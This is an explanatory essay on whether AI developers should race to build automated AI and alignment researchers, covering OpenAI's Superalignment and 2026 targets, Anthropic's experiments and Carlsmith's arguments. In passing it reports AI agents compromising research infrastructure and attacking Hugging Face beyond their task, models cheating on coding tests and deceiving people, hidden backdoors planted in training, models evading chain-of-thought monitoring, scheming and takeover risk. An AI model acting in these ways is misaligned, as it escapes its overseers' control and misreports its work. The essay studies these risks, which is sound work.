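# Automating alignment research as a reason to race towards capable AI researchers

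## What automating alignment research means and how the plan arose

Automating alignment research means using AI systems to do the work of making AI systems safe. That work includes inventing training methods, running experiments to test them, searching models for hidden faults and judging whether a fix works. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, now hand part of it to their own models and want to hand over much more. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly in the hope that such a system could help solve alignment.

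The plan is controversial because an AI that can work out how to make models safe can probably also work out how to make them more powerful, and a company with rivals has strong reasons to want more powerful models.

### The terms

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and to act well when its instructions don't cover a situation. If asked to make failing tests pass, an aligned coding agent fixes the bug, while a misaligned one might delete the tests. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal at hand. Value alignment is whether it holds general principles and extends them sensibly to situations that are unclear, hostile or new. His example of a failure is a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's own agents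 and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions outside their task that went against the spirit of their training. Pachocki means value alignment when he writes about the long-term importance of alignment research.

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, as opposed to making them safe. An example is a training algorithm that lets a model solve harder mathematics problems on the same hardware. Capabilities and alignment research can overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is an alignment method, but Pachocki notes that it was also key to training the first AI assistants.

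An automated AI researcher is an AI system that carries out AI research projects with little human help. For example, if asked whether a certain kind of training data makes models more likely to admit when they don't know something, it would design an experiment, write the code, run it and report the result. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, contrasts this with a system that only answers questions.

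An automated alignment researcher is an automated AI researcher that works on alignment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built several from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Each works on one known fault, such as deception. It searches the literature, proposes a training method and trains a target model for about half an hour to try to improve that model's scores on public safety tests.

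In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. A model might write the training code and choose the experiments for the next model, which then does the same for the one after it. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that such systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". An automated AI researcher is the most obvious missing part of this loop, though it falls short of full recursive self-improvement as long as people decide what to build and when.

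A bounded task, such as bringing a model's rate of deceptive answers on a particular test below one per cent, has a stated end, after which no more capability or effort is needed. With an open-ended goal, more capability always helps. Staying ahead of rivals is the clearest example, because no level of ability is enough if a competitor can reach it too. The distinction doesn't depend on size. Aligning a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would be an enormous job, but it would be bounded if somebody could say what the finished job looks like. Conversely, a company can divide an open-ended goal into thousands of small jobs, each with its own end.

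### From a minimum viable product to Superalignment

In 2022, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed that the field should aim for a "minimum viable product", the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that is already worth having. Leike's alignment MVP was an AI good enough at alignment research, and safe enough, to help align its successors. He reasoned that people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment by themselves, so they should build something that could help look for it.

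He thought this was within reach. The system would work faster than human experts and could try many things in parallel, so it would not have to be smarter than the best of them. It should also be easier to align than a general-purpose AI, because it would need no access to the open internet and would not have to reveal everything it knew as long as it was sometimes helpful. The field had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and automation would let an organisation turn computing power, and therefore money, into alignment progress.

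The plan depends mostly on another of Leike's claims, that evaluation is often easier than generation. A researcher who could never have thought of a good alignment idea may still recognise one, and so could pick the best of a hundred or a million machine-written ideas. If people can't tell good proposals from bad ones, having more of them doesn't help. Leike answered that the same weakness would also block proposals from humans. That is fair, though a misaligned AI might deliberately disguise a bad proposal, which human colleagues seldom do.

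Leike also conceded that a system close in design to an alignment MVP might speed up AI in general more than it speeds up alignment, because experimental alignment research looks much like other machine-learning research day to day. He expected models to automate machine-learning research anyway as they improved, and concluded that work on an alignment MVP would then make no difference to the overall pace. In this form, the proposal is that alignment researchers should make good use of models that are coming regardless, so it gives no reason to hurry.

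OpenAI turned the idea into a company programme in July 2023, when it announced a new team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and then its chief scientist. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), says that existing alignment methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team therefore set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power to "iteratively align superintelligence". A first system that people can still supervise would help to align a somewhat more capable one, which would help to align the next.

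The approach depends on the first system, and the team planned three kinds of work to make it trustworthy. AI assistants would help people evaluate outputs that are hard to judge, and those evaluations would provide a training signal. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. Finally, the researchers would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods detected the misalignment.

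OpenAI gave the team four years and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In a footnote to the announcement, it said that solving the problem includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine-learning and safety community. This gives the project a criterion for success, though a rather soft one, since a community can be wrong or divided. In the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike also argued that if AI capabilities took off quickly, human researchers could not keep up, but automated ones might do thousands of years' worth of work every week.

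Superalignment lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both announced that they were leaving, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI then disbanded the team and said that other research groups would absorb its work, according to Quartz. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August several more safety researchers had left, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner, according to Fortune (2024). Work on the idea continued, partly at a competitor. Kirchner is one of the three researchers behind the 2026 experiments with Claude Opus 4.8, and their paper cites Leike and Sutskever's announcement of Superalignment and keeps the term "automated alignment researcher".

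### OpenAI's targets for 2026 and 2028

OpenAI's next public commitment was to automate AI research. In a livestream in October 2025, Pachocki and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced two targets. They aimed to build an AI with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026, which would speed up human researchers, and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, able to run its own research projects (The Decoder, *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*). Altman's post the next day, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), adds that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and warns, "We may totally fail at this goal".

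Asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, Altman called the term "hugely overloaded" and offered the second target, an automated researcher by March 2028, as the goal instead, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The automated researcher thus became the company's main marker of progress towards very capable AI, whatever its uses for safety.

By June 2026 the wording had softened. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) still put an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's three goals, but they expected that by March 2028 AI working in tandem with staff might do "a significant fraction" of the company's research, which is well short of full autonomy. They also gave alignment as a reason for the goal, because it is a hard research problem and they believed people would need AI systems iterating alongside them to make enough progress on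 it.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI reported that it had reached the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as an AI that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company found that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the human staff's total working time.

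The 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, and doesn't estimate how many researchers the agents could replace. Eight hours spent watching a training run count as much as eight hours spent on a new idea. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

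OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task that researchers had given to agents, and to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the most recent six months had needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim to have built an intern, because the definition is modest enough to allow for human direction.

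Newer figures followed on November 18. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises them:

| Human time the task would take | Success without intervention, March 2026 | Success without intervention, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period. Meanwhile, average running time reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

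The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews about the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

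### From "alignment researcher" to "AI researcher"

In 2023 OpenAI said it would build an automated alignment researcher. In 2026 it says it is building an automated AI researcher and presents alignment as one possible use, adding that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

The broader name may simply be more accurate, since Leike had already observed in 2022 that the two kinds of research involve much the same daily work. Pachocki still lists iterating with the automated researcher on the alignment problem as part of OpenAI's first priority. But he also says that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", a motive that would apply equally if alignment were already solved.

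OpenAI's leaders do not claim that any of this justifies a race. In its September report, the company concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Pachocki calls racing forward regardless of the consequences absurd and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, sets this plea beside the company's account of its own acceleration. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic explains that it is automating alignment research because safety research must keep pace as AI begins to build itself. It is hard to tell from the companies' own statements how far the change of name reflects a change of purpose.

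The safety rationale could give research agents a bounded task or feed an open-ended race. With a bounded task, a developer could say what alignment work the agents must do, how capable they have to be to do it, and when it would stop building stronger ones. In an open-ended race, each new generation of agents becomes a reason to build the next, because rivals have agents too and every stronger model brings its own alignment problem. Which description fits depends on whether alignment can be finished, whether people can trust research that AI systems produce, whether automation speeds up alignment more than capabilities, and whether a developer that gets ahead of its rivals would use the time it gained for safety work.

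## The case for building AI researchers quickly

OpenAI and Anthropic have made their case for building AI researchers soon in pieces, in essays, blog posts and policy documents published between 2022 and 2026. Put together at its strongest, the argument has five steps:

1. Aligning superintelligence will take more research than people can do in time.
2. AI researchers could do that research.
3. Developers can use such systems safely before superintelligence exists.
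4. Rivals will build dangerous AI whatever a careful developer does.
5. So a careful developer should build AI researchers early.

### More work than people can do in time

Altman and Pachocki had already said that "we will need AIs to iterate alongside us" on alignment. In September 2026 Pachocki gave a more specific reason. He thinks the central difficulty is generalisation, meaning how a model applies what it learned in training to situations the training didn't cover. A developer can reward honest behaviour in thousands of test conversations and still not know what the model will do in other settings, such as when it manages other AIs on a month-long project. A good theory of generalisation would let the developer predict this. Pachocki says OpenAI has no satisfactory theory, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone there can develop one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful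 AI".

The case depends heavily on timing. When OpenAI launched Superalignment in 2023, it believed that superintelligence could arrive before 2030. Pachocki now has "a strong expectation" that the pace of the past three years could continue into recursive self-improvement. If AI systems soon do most capabilities research, human alignment researchers will be trying to keep up with machines. Anthropic starts from the same worry in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), asking whether models, which already help to build their successors, can give alignment researchers a similar boost.

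These forecasts may well be right, but they are partly forecasts of the companies' own conduct, because OpenAI and Anthropic help set the pace that they say leaves people too little time. If all the leading developers slowed down, human researchers would have more time, and how much AI help they needed would depend on how hard alignment turned out to be.

### Whether AI could do the work

OpenAI asserts the second premise without arguing for it at length, though the overlap in daily work between alignment and capabilities research makes it plausible. The fuller defence rests on Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) supports this claim with figures from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours reviewing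 it. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree on a little over 60% of them. Leike himself warned that the evidence might not carry over to alignment research, and that work by a hostile author is harder to judge. A malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would approve the code.

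More direct evidence now supports the premise, at least where success is easy to measure. Chen and colleagues built agents whose best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers on alignment failures with public benchmarks.

### Safe enough to use, early enough to help

The plan needs a period in which AI is capable enough to help with alignment but still weak enough for people to supervise. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) gave a reason to expect such a period. It proposed "narrower" systems, with human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and predicted that these would be easier to align than general-purpose systems.

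Leike said such a system wouldn't have to set its own goals, work towards distant ones, remember anything between tasks or run arbitrary code. Developers could damage its knowledge of subjects it didn't need, such as biology. It wouldn't have to compete for customers, so its owners could accept safeguards that made it slow or expensive. His example of a fairly safe system was a theorem prover, which nobody has to trust because a separate program checks every proof.

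The research agents of 2026 are very different. They are general-purpose models that write and run code for hours at a time, and in July OpenAI discovered that some of them had compromised its research infrastructure. The premise could still be true, but the main reason for believing it in 2022 was that the helper would be much tamer than the systems it helped to align. That leaves the weaker claim that today's agents fall well short of superintelligence and people can still watch them.

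AI models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's main method is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working on a problem. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, which OpenAI often does have to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing any. He hopes to improve the method, partly by training monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly, but he expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing constraint on AI progress in general.

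OpenAI acknowledged this danger in its 2022 plan, which says that the least capable models able to help "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned", in which case "we won't get much help from our own systems". Leike, who now works at Anthropic, has since become more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he writes that the problem "increasingly looks solvable", although he also recalls that early reasoning models cheated on coding tests and often deceived people. Nobody has shown how long the useful period lasts, or that it exists for the hardest alignment problems.

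### Rivals and the frontier

The last two steps concern competition. Leike's prediction that researchers would automate machine learning anyway is a narrow version of the fourth step. Anthropic makes a broader claim in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models in January 2026, where it calls its own existence "a calculated bet" that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* added that a slowdown that only let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

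Anthropic's argument is conditional on powerful AI coming regardless. It is a reasonable guess that powerful AI is coming regardless of what any one company does, but it is much less clear that it is coming regardless of what all of them do. Each company that presses on because of its rivals is also one of the rivals that the others cite as a reason to press on.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had already argued that safety research needs frontier models, for four reasons. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, in which case researchers couldn't study them in smaller models. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, work only when the models are capable enough. Researchers also need to see how methods work as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of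 this will probably have to come from experiments on them. Anthropic adds that buying access to another company's model isn't enough, because some of this work requires building and retraining models in-house.

These are good reasons for safety researchers to have large models. But they are reasons to study the models, and a company can study a frontier model without asking it to do research or being the first to build it. Anthropic's conduct at the time fitted that reading. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, chose to use it for safety research ahead of public release, and started deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also kept most of its capabilities research private to avoid speeding up the field.

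By 2026 Anthropic was using its models to build their successors. Anthropic says that in the second quarter of that year its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, much of it written by Claude. The company thinks this figure overstates the gain in productivity, but says AI has made its work much faster.

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic acknowledges "a difficult trade-off" between doing research on large models and hastening dangerous technology. The researcher Andy Matuschak found this unpersuasive, objecting in his notes on the essay that Anthropic never discusses the "enormous net incentives to accelerate" that its founders, funders and employees will face, or how its actions will affect other labs. He argues that if the company expects to resist those incentives, it needs to explain how.

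### Three reasons that need different things

An automated AI researcher could do alignment research, help build defences against other AI and keep its developer at the frontier. These purposes differ greatly in how capable the AI must be and in whether any level of capability is ever enough. They are easily treated as a single safety rationale because one system would serve all three.

An AI used for alignment research has to be good enough to help make its successor safe. A company can use it for this without releasing it publicly, and its findings are just as useful if a competitor built a similar system six months earlier. The task could be bounded, at least for one generation of models, if somebody specified how safe the successor had to be.

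Pachocki calls defence "the strongest argument I see for continuing to train much smarter models quickly". His most immediate concern is cybersecurity. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only "a narrow window" in which to use the best available ones to secure critical systems. After that he expects agents trained to do harm, which may go further than their operators intended, and agents with their own objectives that bargain with, trick or blackmail people. He also mentions engineered pathogens. Defensive AI would protect infrastructure, counter rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

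A defensive system has to become more capable whenever attackers do. It also has to be in use wherever attacks might come, which is why Pachocki says defence will be a primary focus of OpenAI's deployment. The need for defence is a real reason to want strong models, but a weaker reason to want AI researchers in particular, because a model can find and repair software flaws without doing AI research.

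Intelligence may not be the bottleneck either. Within weeks of starting a security project with its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. The difficulty then was patching them fast enough. Better models could write more of the patches, but the organisations that run the software still have to test and install them.

The third purpose, staying at the frontier, is Pachocki's stated motive for pursuing recursive self-improvement. He compares this pursuit with a decision OpenAI made around 2017. Its researchers had seen that more computing power kept producing better results, so OpenAI sought far more of it than planned. It believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and so "influence the impacts of AGI". *The Checklist*, an essay by a safety researcher at Anthropic, gives a more practical motive: the company's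 ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, so too little computing power or a botched training run would threaten the safety work too.

This is the most open-ended of the three purposes, but they are easily merged, as Pachocki's essay shows. He says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it gave the subject more attention, but doesn't prioritise this because of "the urgency we feel about RSI and automated alignment research". He presents recursive self-improvement (RSI) and alignment as one priority, although a company could feel great urgency about alignment and none about RSI.

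### The limits that developers set themselves

None of the companies concludes that everyone should go as fast as possible. Pachocki rejects racing "at all costs" and says the need for defences must not become an excuse for recklessness. He also writes that OpenAI's pursuit of recursive self-improvement to stay at the frontier doesn't imply that greatly accelerating AI research is "the right collective action".

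He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wants companies' voluntary safety policies to become mandatory standards for continued development, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

OpenAI is similarly guarded in its statement from the same day. It gives alignment and defence as reasons to develop automated research, but adds that these reasons "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It says it doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely and can't assume that safety will keep pace with capabilities. It promises to slow or stop work that it can't make safe enough, and cites a pause in some of its training that summer as an example.

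Anthropic is "least certain" about how alignment would get solved if models fully designed their own successors. Capable, well-aligned models might discover solutions that people haven't found, or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might grow with each generation. People might be unable to tell which was happening. In 2023 Anthropic also said that if alignment turned out to be practically impossible, it would gather the evidence and argue for a halt.

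These qualifications considerably weaken the case for speed. A company that doesn't know how to complete the process safely can claim only that arriving early would give it a chance to look for a solution to alignment.

### Whether the argument is circular

Writing in Fortune, Kahn finds a circular argument in Pachocki's essay. In Kahn's words, "the answer to the dangers of powerful AI is building more powerful AI". He also thinks this argument fits poorly with Pachocki's hope for slowdowns.

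The argument about defence isn't circular, because it doesn't assume its own conclusion. Pachocki is worried about "other AI", much as a country might buy air defences because its neighbour has bombers. But Kahn's complaint is partly right. A model that can find security holes in order to close them can also find them in order to break in, so one company's defence looks like a new danger to everyone else. Some of the danger also comes from inside the company, as OpenAI learned when its own agents attacked Hugging Face.

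Leike gave a better reply for alignment research four years before Kahn's article. The AI that does the research can be weaker than the AI it helps to align, so nobody has to trust a superintelligence to make one safe. Superalignment planned to work upwards in this way, one system at a time. Leike added that automation would let a company move computing power from capabilities to alignment whenever its safety methods fell short, which he thought would be easier than persuading colleagues to stop work they were excited about.

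This answers the charge of circularity, provided that the first system is safe enough to use and that each one can be trusted to help with the next. It doesn't answer the objection to haste, because people can use each system to help with the next at any speed, and going slowly gives them more time to check each one before they rely on it.

Pachocki's two positions are also compatible. He can think that OpenAI should keep up while others press ahead, and that everyone would be better off slowing down together. But every developer could sincerely hold this view, and none of them would slow down.

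### What the case for speed adds

A case for automating alignment research needs only the first three steps, and the first can be much weaker. Even if people could solve alignment by themselves, there would be a case for using AI if it helped them do more or better work than they could alone and they could use it safely. Someone who accepts this could wait for suitable models to appear and then use them.

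The case for building AI researchers quickly depends on the strong version of the first step, with its deadline, and on the claim that rivals will build dangerous AI anyway. It also needs some further assumptions. Building AI researchers early must make a difference, for instance by giving a careful developer more time to use them before dangerous systems appear. Rivals must not speed up by the same amount in response, and the developer must spend the time it gains on safety.

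Leike's prediction that automated research will happen anyway is not a reason to build AI researchers quickly, because alignment researchers would then get their help without anyone rushing. The reasons given for wanting them sooner are mostly about defence and competition.

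## The case for automating alignment research without hurrying capabilities

A person can want AI to do alignment research without wanting more capable AI to arrive sooner. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the fullest version of this position in two 2025 essays, *AI for AI safety* and *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He was then working at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, though his writing represents only his own views.

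Carlsmith shares OpenAI's worry that alignment may take more work than human researchers can do in time. But his proposals are about how people use capable AI once they have it.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI speeds up capabilities research, which can end in recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, people use AI that they can already run safely to get better at handling more capable AI. Once they can run the more capable AI safely, they use it for safety work too.

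He describes the contest between the loops in terms of a developer's capability frontier, the most capable AI it has built, and its safety range, the most capable AI it could make safe. The developer is in trouble if the frontier overtakes the range. The safety loop can prevent this by expanding the range quickly, mainly through alignment research. It can also help people restrain the frontier, for instance if AI systems forecast the risks of the next model or check that a rival is keeping to an agreement.

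Suppose that AI labour lets a company make three years of capabilities progress in one year, while its alignment researchers still work at human speed. After a year, the capability frontier has moved three times as far as the safety range. Unless alignment is easy or the company holds back, it will soon build something it can't control. This is why Carlsmith thinks the safety loop has to keep up and regards automated alignment research as its most important part.

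He acknowledges that the model is very simple. A commenter on the essay objected that every developer has its own frontier and safety range, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. A company that keeps its frontier within its safety range does little to protect anyone from a rival that doesn't.

### A higher bar for the alignment MVP

Carlsmith borrows the term "alignment MVP" from Leike but requires more than useful help. His version must safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. It need not be superintelligent, and people may still check its work and step in when they find a problem.

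He argues that people should aim for such a system before they try to align a superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, and some weaker systems probably would too, so building an MVP can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence. If human researchers could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also do it with expert AI help. Building an MVP first therefore works whenever humans could succeed alone, and perhaps in some cases where they would fail.

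This is a good argument about technical difficulty, but it leaves out the danger that a less careful manager, or a thief, could use an alignment MVP to advance frontier capabilities. Carlsmith recognises that AI at this level is probably capable enough to drive rapid capabilities progress, so his plan depends on how people choose to use that AI.

### Experiments first, concepts later

Alignment research is hard to automate if nobody can tell good work from bad, so Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. The easiest kind to check aims to improve a number, such as a score on a safety test. A harder kind resembles ordinary science, in which researchers design experiments, interpret the results and test the interpretation with further experiments or mathematics. The hardest is conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it.

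His examples of empirical work include a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned. Anyone who doubts their explanation of this result can change the training data and rerun the experiment. His examples of conceptual work include a 2022 attempt by Kenton and colleagues to define precisely what makes something an agent. A definition can be neat and still miss what matters about agents, and there may be no experiment that would reveal this.

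Conceptual research, in Carlsmith's sense, differs from other research in how people can check it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions.

He would automate the empirical work first. Scientists have a good record of judging such work, and AI is unusually easy to experiment on, since researchers can alter a model, look inside it and rerun tests at computer speed. The automated researchers would then run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging work that people can't check directly.

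One such experiment would keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields, who couldn't judge string theory on their own, would then try to reproduce the results with the AI's help. If they reached the known answers, the method would have let them judge work beyond their own expertise. For philosophy, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI help lets those people spot the mistakes.

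Other experiments would study the AI itself. Researchers could train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones whose answers they can still check, and use the results to predict how it will behave on problems whose answers nobody can check. They could also improve the tools for reading a model's internal activity. If enough of this worked, people would have grounds to trust an AI's conceptual research without being able to verify each conclusion.

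The last step is a big extrapolation, because someone knows the right answer in the string theory test but nobody knows how a superintelligence will behave. Carlsmith concedes that these experiments are harder to run on conceptual subjects. He suggests starting with narrow questions that philosophers mostly agree on, or with forecasts of events that happened after the model's training cutoff.

He is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. He compares this with building an AI physicist, which wouldn't necessarily require much new physics. But he says the case for trusting an alignment MVP would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of the risk. People would have to do some of the work that is hardest to check before they had an AI they could trust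 to help with it.

The results of 2026 mostly support the easier part of Carlsmith's scheme. The agents built by Chen and colleagues outperformed experienced researchers at raising scores on public benchmarks. This is real alignment progress, and it came within about a year of his essay, but it is much easier than judging whether a definition of agency is any good.

### Three conditions and a judgement of the odds

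Carlsmith names three conditions for success. People must be able to evaluate the research well enough, including the parts that no experiment or proof can settle. Either the AIs must not be scheming (pursuing a hidden objective), or people must be able to get safe, expert work out of them anyway. And developers must supply enough time, computing power, staff and training data.

Carlsmith thinks the plan could easily fail for the mundane reason that it lacks resources. Alignment is a young field, with few experts and few examples of excellent work for an AI to learn from. A company might build an alignment MVP and then give it too little computing power, or reach dangerous capabilities before the MVP had done enough research. Carlsmith offers no clever solution, and thinks developers have to put in the money and effort and somebody has to make time for the work.

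In the spring of 2025 he thought there was "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, though failure on any of the three conditions was "unfortunately plausible". He gave no probability. By November he was more pessimistic, which he attributes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* to working through the plan in detail. He says the plan amounts to getting lucky or getting the AIs to solve the problem, and calls it "nowhere near good enough". He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits.

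These judgements are compatible, since the best available plan can have a fair chance of working and still be reckless to rely on. The later judgement matters more for anyone deciding whether to hurry. Carlsmith thinks medical and economic benefits can't currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence, and that the only viable excuse for developing it is that someone else may build it anyway.

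### From using AI researchers to hastening them

Planning to use capable AI for alignment research if it arrives does not imply that we should make it arrive sooner. Similarly, a couple can agree to put any inheritance towards the mortgage without wanting their parents to die early.

Carlsmith responds to the worry that his plan would speed up capabilities by arguing that efforts to use AI for safety needn't make AI labour available any earlier. They can focus on making sure that people use a lot of it for safety once it exists. A developer could prepare with the models it already has by reserving computing power for alignment, writing the software that agents need to run alignment experiments, and collecting examples of good research.

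He doesn't apply the distinction strictly. He often favours speeding up applications that are especially useful for safety, above all those that overlap little with capabilities research. He also thinks safety researchers shouldn't hold back much for fear of helping capabilities, because companies already spend so much on capabilities that a safety project will probably add little. That argument is reasonable for a small research group, but OpenAI and Anthropic can't use it to defend their own capabilities programmes, because their spending is what makes other groups' contributions small by comparison.

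To justify hastening the arrival of AI researchers, and not just using them, a developer needs a further claim about timing. Suppose AI good enough for alignment research arrives in year *H*, and AI too dangerous to control arrives in year *D*. The time available for automated alignment research is then *D* − *H* years. If a burst of capabilities work brings both dates forward by a year, this period stays the same length, and people have one year less to prepare for it.

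Hurrying lengthens the period only if it brings *H* forward by more than it brings *D* forward. A developer might do that by training an existing model specifically for alignment work. A general push for automated AI researchers is much less promising, because those researchers can also bring *D* forward.

### Distant rivals and close ones

The calculation changes if a rival might build the dangerous system. A company might expect to have an alignment MVP in 2028 and its nearest rival to have nothing comparable until 2031. The nearest danger is then the company's own next model, which it can postpone, so it can spend up to three years running its MVP on alignment before it builds anything stronger. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith calls this kind of pause "burning a lead".

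Even here, the company would gain something by hurrying. With an MVP in 2027, it would have four years instead of three, as long as the rival didn't speed up in response or steal the technology. But it would also have a year less to prepare for its first really risky system, and it would have had three years to work with anyway. This company would benefit greatly from automating alignment research, but much less from hurrying.

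Now suppose the rival is three months behind. Automation becomes more urgent, because human researchers won't get far in three months. Yet the company can't gain much time by racing. It might extend its lead to four months, but the rival would probably speed up in response, and both would reach dangerous AI sooner. If the company slowed down alone, the rival would overtake it. The company would get substantially more time only if both slowed down.

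Whether racing is rational in this position depends on what the rival would do if you didn't race. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries and invented numbers. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes.

When the other country is certain to rush, there is a strong case for rushing too, because it cuts the extinction risk from 60% to 50% and gives you more influence over the world that follows. When the other country holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Holding back is then the better choice, unless you think coming first is worth an extra 40 percentage points of risk. This is a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better to defect whatever the other does.

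Different numbers could lead to a different conclusion, and a rival who doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless, as Carlsmith admits. Still, the example shows that anyone arguing for racing has to establish both that a rival is close and that it is likely to rush even if others hold back. A country that loudly assumes its opponent will rush may provoke it into doing so.

### What researchers would automate with

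Defenders of racing can fairly reply that alignment research can't be automated without frontier systems. A company that had stopped improving its models in 2023 could not have built the research agents of 2026. Carlsmith concedes part of this in a footnote, noting that if people hold back capabilities, the safety loop stalls too, because it has no better AI to use.

But this shows only that the work requires AI of a certain ability, not that developers must get there quickly or keep going afterwards. Carlsmith calls the useful range of ability the "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but can't disempower humanity, given people's safeguards. If people can manage only a short pause, the best time for it may be when AI is in this range, since AI can then do useful safety research during the pause.

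Carlsmith distrusts using this as a reason to race to the sweet spot and then stop. He writes that plans to race to the brink and stop at the last second "justifiably invite skepticism", because the race creates momentum and it is doubtful that anyone will stop in time. Slowing down earlier might also make it easier to slow down later, since governments and companies would have had practice. The sweet spot is also more dangerous than any earlier point, because the AI there may be only one step, or one failed safeguard, from being able to take over.

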